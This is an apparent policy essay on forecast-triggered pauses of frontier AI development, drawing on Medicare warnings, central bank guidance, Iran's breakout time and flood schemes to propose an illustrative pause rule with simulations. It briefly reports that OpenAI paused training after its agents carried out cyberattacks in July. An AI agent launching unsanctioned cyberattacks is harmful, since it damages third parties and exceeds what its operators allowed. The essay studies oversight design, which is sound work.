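Each year, Medicare's trustees forecast whether general revenue will pay for more than 45% of the program's spending in the current year or any of the next six, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2018). If they forecast this in two consecutive annual reports, the second report carries a funding warning. The president must then send Congress a proposal to fix the problem within 15 days of the next budget, and Congress must consider it under a faster procedure than usual.

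Requiring two reports keeps a single odd forecast from triggering a warning, but it also causes delay. The trustees projected a breach in their 2017 report but not in their 2016 report, so the warning had to wait until 2018.

The trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. AARP (2026) counts the 2026 warning as the ninth in a row, which makes 16 in total. After the first 11, presidents had sent Congress one proposal, from the George W. Bush administration in February 2008, and Congress had passed no law in response. Even in 2008 the duty to respond was in doubt, because Bush had signalled when signing the law that the government wouldn't necessarily do so, as the Senate Budget Committee (2008) noted.

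The warning has been neglected partly because nothing happens to a president who ignores it, and partly because many people think it measures the wrong thing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2008) objected that the 45% limit rules out some reasonable ways of improving Medicare's finances. For example, if Congress put more income tax money into Medicare, the programme would be better funded, but the share paid from general revenue would rise. A politician who preferred that solution had no reason to treat the warning as a sign of trouble.

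In the same report as the 45% forecast, the trustees also predict when Medicare's hospital trust fund will run out. They currently expect that to happen in 2033, when the fund's income will cover only 89% of its costs. Congress has never let the fund run out, according to AARP. If it did, hospitals wouldn't be paid in full and voters would notice, whereas everyone can carry on as before when Congress ignores the 45% rule. An AI trigger that only obliges a regulator to hold a meeting or publish a plan would probably be ignored too.

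### Central banks that promised low interest rates

After the 2008 financial crisis, interest rates in the US and Britain were already close to zero, so their central banks tried to stimulate the economy by promising to keep them there. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it would keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%. The promise applied only while the Federal Reserve projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and the public's longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady. The Bank of England (2013) promised in August 2013 not to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%.

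Both promises combined a level trigger on unemployment with a forecast trigger on inflation, which served as an escape clause. In Britain, the promise would lapse if the Bank's policy committee judged that inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months. It would also lapse if medium-term inflation expectations rose too far, or if the Bank's financial stability committee saw a serious threat to the financial system, according to Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision*.

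The inflation clause is one of the few official rules to state the probability that would trigger it, which was 50%. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* specifies the arithmetic. Members would average the probabilities of inflation at or above 2.5% in each of the relevant quarters, initially the first two of 2015. If the probabilities had been 45% and 53%, the average of 49% would have kept the promise in force, even though inflation was more likely than not to reach 2.5% in the second quarter. One of the nine members, Martin Weale, voted against the guidance because he wanted the clause to have a shorter horizon, as the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) record.

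The committee made the promise, produced the inflation forecast and judged whether the clause applied, so it was unlikely to be found in breach of its own rule. Outsiders could still compare the Bank's conditions with their own forecasts, as the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, did in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (December 2013).

In the end, the inflation forecasts didn't matter. In August 2013 the Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to reach 7%, but it almost got there within six months. Employment had risen quickly while output per worker stagnated, so the economy was still weak and the Bank didn't want to raise rates. In February 2014 it replaced the threshold with a looser description of how much spare capacity it wanted used up. The Federal Reserve dropped its own threshold a month later, with unemployment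 at 6.7%, and first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

Neither bank broke its promise, since each had said only that rates would stay low *at least* until the threshold. But the public could learn little from the threshold about when rates would rise. The banks had chosen unemployment as an easily measured sign of economic recovery, but it reached the set level without that recovery. Backstops could have the same problem as forecasts. An AI benchmark could reach its danger level long before the ability it stands for does, and officials would then have to choose between pausing unnecessarily and publicly backing down.

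### Keeping Iran a year from a bomb

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was based on an estimate of breakout time, the idea behind the AI proposal from September 2026. Breakout time here meant how long Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. US officials thought it had been two to three months before the deal. The deal aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years, long enough for other countries to notice and respond. The estimate doesn't include the additional time needed to build a working weapon.

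Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the type that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for a bomb. Centrifuges do this work at a fairly steady rate, so

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / work the centrifuges can do in a year

The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. Making enough material for a bomb from that stockpile, topped up with natural uranium, takes about 4,400 units of enrichment work. If each centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550, so breakout takes just under 12 months. This rough calculation matches the official estimate.

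People disagreed about which numbers to put into this formula. The breakout time is 14 months if each centrifuge does 0.75 units a year, and 10 and a half months if each does 1 unit. A larger disagreement was over roughly 1,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type, which Iran had to disconnect and store. Critics of the deal argued that Iran could reinstall them during a breakout. If Iran could switch them on immediately and each did 4 units a year, the time would fall to about six months.

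These arguments never reopened the deal, because it limited the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of enriched uranium, both of which inspectors could measure. The negotiators used the forecast to set those limits but not to judge compliance. A regulator could likewise use a forecast to choose a limit on computing power for AI and then enforce only that limit. This works less well if a new training method produces much more capable AI with the same computing power.

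The US left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, when breakout time was about a year and inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021. In early 2023 a senior US defence official put breakout time at about 12 days, and in July 2024 the secretary of state put it at one or two weeks.

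The formula makes the collapse less surprising. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, when centrifuges have to remove a huge amount of unwanted material. Going from 60% to 90% takes only about 60 of the 4,400 units, which the original 5,060 centrifuges could in principle do in five days. A country at 60% has therefore done almost all the work, even though it is only two thirds of the way to 90% by percentage. The AI proposal measures its margin in time because distance along a scale can similarly misrepresent how much work remains.

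No rule specified what should happen once breakout time fell below a year. The deal let its members restore UN sanctions if Iran seriously violated its terms, but didn't require them to. Britain, France and Germany started that process in August 2025, six years after the first breaches. By then Israel and the US had bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and inspectors could no longer check the stockpile, which any new estimate of breakout time would depend on.

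### Automatic rules and officials' discretion

In these cases, the response generally followed the forecast more closely when officials had less left to decide. The flood fund started releasing money within four hours of the readiness alarm, and the Colorado cuts took effect without further negotiation. By contrast, presidents mostly ignored the Medicare warnings, and the European governments waited six years to restore sanctions. The cases also differ in many other ways, including how much the action cost and who bore the cost, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

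*How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* (Scott 2023) describes a flood scheme in Nepal much like the one in Bangladesh, except that the UN's coordinating office had the discretion to stop a payout after the trigger had fired. It stopped one in 2022 because local forecasts were unreliable, several people suspected a false alarm, and the fund had enough money for only one payout. The water receded after two hours, and the small flood that followed affected only one of the areas in the scheme. That October the trigger fired again for a much larger flood, and the World Food Programme sent cash to 12,275 households.

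The people Scott interviewed mostly liked the power to stop a payout. Some wanted a matching power to start one when the trigger hadn't fired. Others feared that either power would let politics into the decision or make the scheme seem unreliable. In Scott's *The future of Anticipatory Action*, part of the case for automatic triggers is that people tend to "wait and see", a habit a trigger should overcome.

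Whether an official should have the power to cancel a response depends on how large a loss the response would prevent. Suppose a trigger fires 100 times, the danger is real in 20 of those cases, and each response costs 1 unit. An official with good judgement cancels 40 of the 80 false alarms, which saves 40 units, but also cancels two of the 20 responses to real danger. If each of those two would have prevented a loss of 10 units, cancelling them has a net cost of 18, and the official still saves 22 overall. If each would have prevented a loss of 50, the net cost is 98, and it would be better to let every response go ahead. The two policies break even when the loss is 21 times the cost of a response.

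Nepal's coordinating office was well placed to use its own judgment. A mistake would have meant late aid, and the office could save the money for another flood. It also had no stake in the outcome, since it received none of the funds. An official who cancels an AI pause might not get a second chance, and would face heavy pressure from the companies affected. This is a reason to give officials more freedom over cheap measures than over expensive ones meant to prevent a catastrophe. For the expensive ones, letting officials delay the response by a few days, with written reasons, would allow them to catch an obvious error without waiting indefinitely.

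Fully automatic rules repeat their mistakes. The Colorado rule relied on a biased forecast for years. When its result became unacceptable, officials got around the rule by changing the accounting. It would have been better to write an exception into the rule in advance, as the Bank of England did with its three escape clauses.

### Forecasts that nobody has been able to score

River forecasters learn every year how accurate their forecasts were. Wang and colleagues had 12 years of Lake Powell projections, so they could measure the bias in them, and Hassan could tell that the 2020 flood forecast was a day late. Designers of pilots' collision alarms could also learn from millions of simulated encounters.

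Severe floods are much rarer than forecasts, even on a river that floods every summer. Hassan's estimate that the readiness alarm would miss 60% of activations is based on three misses out of five. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Three decades of data were enough to correct the ordinary forecasts but not to establish how often the trigger fails in severe floods. A regulator with only a handful of AI capability crossings to study would face at least as much uncertainty.

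Frequent scoring also doesn't help unless someone acts on the scores. The flood agencies improved their scheme between activations because they controlled it. On the Colorado River, a better forecast means less water for somebody, so the states have a reason to resist it. An AI regulator should therefore decide how the forecasting method will change if its forecasts turn out to be biased, before anyone knows which companies the correction would hurt.

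Iran didn't attempt a breakout while the deal was in force, so nobody can say whether the one-year estimate was right. Governments could still rely on it to some extent, because inspectors checked the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile, and physicists know how much work enrichment takes. AI forecasters can check some of the equivalent inputs, such as how many chips a company has and how fast its models are improving, but nobody knows how much work remains between today's models and a critical capability.

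## Writing the whole rule, with a worked example

A legislature can't wait for someone to measure how much work remains, so its rule has to work even when forecasts are poor. The illustrative rule below combines parts from earlier sections, and a real legislature would need to replace the round numbers with its own.

1. The critical capability is AI that could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, released or not. Three independent judges decide whether a system qualifies.
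2. Forecasters estimate the probability that any company will reach this capability within 12 months and within 24, assuming that companies follow their plans and the government imposes no restrictions. The official reading gives 50% of the weight to a panel of 15 people, 25% to AI evaluators with inside access and 25% to a fitted trend.
3. Action starts in three steps, at readings of 10% within 24 months, 10% within 12 months and 25% within 12 months.
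4. Forecasters report on the first Monday of each month, and the regulator publishes the reading within a week.
5. A three-member board certifies that the forecasters followed the procedure. It can delay a step once, by up to seven days and with written reasons, but it can't substitute its own forecast.
6. A step starts after two consecutive readings at or above its threshold, without rounding.
7. A pause ends after two consecutive readings below 15%, or when auditors confirm that the required safeguards work. The first two steps end after two readings below 5%.
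8. As a backstop, a pause starts at once if any model scores 88 on the capability index, and lasts until auditors confirm the safeguards.
9. If a source doesn't report, the regulator uses the highest reading from the other sources in its place.
10. The legislature reviews the rule every year and votes on whether to continue any pause that reaches nine months. Changes to the definition in clause 1 take effect after six months.

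Clause 1 borrows half of a threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other half is met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. That test is hard to apply, since METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle whether progress there has doubled. Anthropic also revised its threshold in April and again in July, and a binding rule should be harder to change than a company's policy.

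Clause 9 removes a reason to withhold data. Suppose the panel forecasts 20%, the AI evaluators forecast 30% and the trend projection is 32%. The reading is 25.5%, just enough for a pause. If a company cut off the evaluators' access and the regulator reweighted the other two, the reading would fall to 24%. Under clause 9, it would rise to 26%.

### Three levels of action

| Reading | What companies must do | What the government does |
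|---|---|---|
| 10% within 24 months | Admit auditors and report how they use their computing power | Checks the reports |
| 10% within 12 months | Use at most 25% of their computing power to improve capabilities | Drafts legal orders and tests its monitoring |
| 25% within 12 months | Use computing power only to serve customers or for published safety research | Enforces the pause |

Under the cost-loss rule, the cheaper measures start at lower probabilities. If the forecast is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.6, the three steps start when the median crossing date is about 52, 26 and 18 months away.

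The second step is a limited slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research, and that quadrupling the computing power used for this research only doubles the pace of progress. Under those assumptions, limiting capability research to 25% of the laboratory's computing power slows progress by about 29%.

The AI Futures Project warns that during the pause, companies allowed only to serve customers could still stockpile training data and make their existing models cheaper to run. Auditors would need to watch for both, or progress could jump when the pause ends.

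### What the waiting period and the release threshold cost

Waiting for a second reading uses up a month of lead time whenever the alarm is real, but it filters out random errors. Suppose the true probability stays at 20%, but each reading has a 10% chance of mistakenly coming out at 25% or more. If one reading were enough, the chance of a needless pause within a year would be 72%. Requiring two in a row cuts it to 10%, provided the errors are independent. Forecasters who make a mistake one month may well repeat it the next, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

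Ending a pause at 15% instead of 25% makes it last longer. If the forecast falls by 2 points a month from 35%, two consecutive readings below 25% take seven months and two below 15% take twelve. If the alarm was false, the extra five months are needless delay. But if the pause started and ended at 25%, a forecast hovering around that level could start and stop it repeatedly. The lower threshold also means that development resumes when the median crossing is at least 22 months away, compared with 18 if the pause ended at 25%.

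Because a forecast of capability may never fall during a pause, clause 7 also lets development restart once the safeguards work.

### Three paths, month by month

In this simulation, the capability index starts at 70 and has been rising 1 point a month. AI reaches the dangerous capability at 100. Each month, forecasters divide the points remaining to 100 by the average monthly gain over the past six months. They use the result as the median of a lognormal forecast with a log standard deviation of 0.6. The safeguards take 18 months to build, and work on them starts at the second step.

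On the steady path, the index keeps rising 1 point a month and reaches 100 in month 30. On the other two paths, a new training method adds 10 points in month 9. The index then either rises 2 points a month, reaching 100 in month 15, or stalls at 88. The table shows the index on each path if nobody restricted development, with the 12-month forecast in brackets.

| Month | Steady | Acceleration | Stall |
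|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 (6%) | 70 (6%) | 70 (6%) |
| 5 | 75 (11%) | 75 (11%) | 75 (11%) |
| 6 | 76 (12%) | 76 (12%) | 76 (12%) |
| 8 | 78 (16%) | 78 (16%) | 78 (16%) |
| 9 | 79 (18%) | 88 (94%) | 88 (94%) |
| 10 | 80 (20%) | 90 (97%) | 88 (92%) |
| 12 | 82 (24.96%) | 94 (over 99%) | 88 (88%) |
| 13 | 83 (28%) | 96 (over 99%) | 88 (84%) |
| 14 | 84 (32%) | 98 (over 99%) | 88 (80%) |
| 15 | 85 (35%) | 100 (crossing) | 88 (0%) |
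| 16 | 86 (40%) | | 88 (0%) |

On every path, the audits start in month 1 and the limited slowdown in month 6. On the steady path, the reading in month 12 would have counted if the regulator had rounded it to 25%. Because clause 6 rules that out, the pause starts in month 14 instead of month 13.

The next table shows when the pause starts and how much warning it gives. A month of pause counts as needless if AI would otherwise have been more than 12 months from the crossing, or would never have crossed. The third row uses the acceleration path but assumes the forecasters dismiss the jump as a quirk of the test and keep forecasting steady progress.

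| Path | Backstop | Pause starts | Lead time in months | Needless months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | With or without | Month 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Acceleration | Without | Month 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Acceleration | With | Month 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Acceleration, jump dismissed | Without | Month 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Acceleration, jump dismissed | With | Month 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Stall | Without | Month 10 | No crossing | 6 |
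| Stall | With | Month 9 | No crossing | 15 |

If the forecasters react to the jump, the backstop gains only the month otherwise lost to the waiting period. If they don't, it gains five months. On the stall path, though, the backstop keeps the pause going until the safeguards are ready in month 24, unless the legislature votes to end the pause in month 18. In month 9, the regulator can't tell whether progress will continue or stall, because the evidence is the same on both paths.

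One compromise would be to let a single reading above 50% start a pause. If the forecasters react to the jump, this would also start the pause in month 9, and on the stall path the pause could still end in month 16. But it wouldn't help if the forecasters dismissed the jump, which is when the backstop matters most.

The simulation makes the stall easier to recognise than it would be in practice. Once a pause starts, nobody can see how fast the index would have risen, so forecasters would have to judge from whatever small experiments the rule still allowed. The formula also drops the forecast from 80% to zero in a month, which a careful panel wouldn't do. The simulation leaves out the effect of the limited slowdown, which would delay the crossing on the steady path from month 30 to about month 40.

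### Whether anyone would carry out the pause

Presidents mostly ignored the Medicare warnings, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise to pause. From September 2023, its policy committed it to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment.

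Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a second reason. The company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

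The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote in its later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the commitment. He also thinks that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Yet Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks that pausing only because of it would have been a mistake. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that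 other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic did delay pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

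The delay may hurt Anthropic more than it slows AI. Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, since other research continues. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said that OpenAI also paused training after its agents' cyberattacks in July (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Companies do sometimes stop for safety reasons, but both of these companies decided for themselves whether to stop and for how long.

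A longer pause would meet more resistance. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

Anthropic's July policy still promises to delay development if the company has a clear lead in automated research, or if all its main competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. This suggests that companies would accept a pause more readily if it applied to their competitors too. The example rule therefore binds every company at once. It also leaves the forecast and its certification to outsiders. Once the threshold is reached, the pause starts without a vote, so its opponents don't benefit from delay. No clause, however, can prevent a determined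 legislature from repealing the rule.

### Pausing while a rival continues

A law that binds only American companies gives foreign rivals time to catch up. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month, then

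catch-up time = (1 / δ) × ln(1 + δG / a)

In this constant-speed version, the follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six of the 12 months.

On the steady path, the example rule's pause lasts ten months, until the safeguards are ready in month 24, so American companies would keep a small lead. On the acceleration path, it lasts 14 or 15 months, and the follower would overtake them. The vote at nine months would let the legislature restart development before that happened, but the safeguards would not be finished.

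Pausing alone might still be worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. But this assumes that the first country to build AI better than top human experts ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both countries go on to build it, the pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%.

The type of slowdown also matters. The specimen could have required companies to wait before using a new model for research. Lifland projects that a 60 to 90-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months. But in Gan's scenario, making researchers use older models raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Requiring companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety and at most 5%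 on capabilities spreads the delay more evenly and cuts the chance to 41%. That is a reason to limit computing power in the second step, although the specimen's 25% limit is much looser.

### Why an international pause gets harder to verify

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so a country that secretly restarts later has more computing power to use. Gan estimates that the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who need ten months to uncover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow after a year.

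Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive. In Gan's example, cheating stops being worthwhile if monitoring would uncover it at an average rate of at least

0.383 / w

times a month, where w is the number of months left in which to respond. At the start, with w at 12, that is about 0.032. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, because the monitoring would then cost more than it gains from the agreement. The required rate reaches this limit when w falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

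If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least until month 31.8. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, it would fail after 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original cost of monitoring the agreement would never start.

These dates are not predictions, because Gan chose illustrative values for how much each country cares about winning and surviving. The standard for deterrence is also low, requiring only that cheating not benefit a country on average. With just enough monitoring to meet that standard, a secret restart would still go undetected for long enough to succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

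The falling catch-up time seems more robust than any of the dates, since it depends only on a fixed gap and growing computing power. An international version of the specimen should therefore require faster detection as the pause goes on, or limit the number of new chips. Avoiding an early start also matters more for an international version, because the four needless months on the steady path would use up about a fifth of the 18.9 months that Gan's agreement can last.
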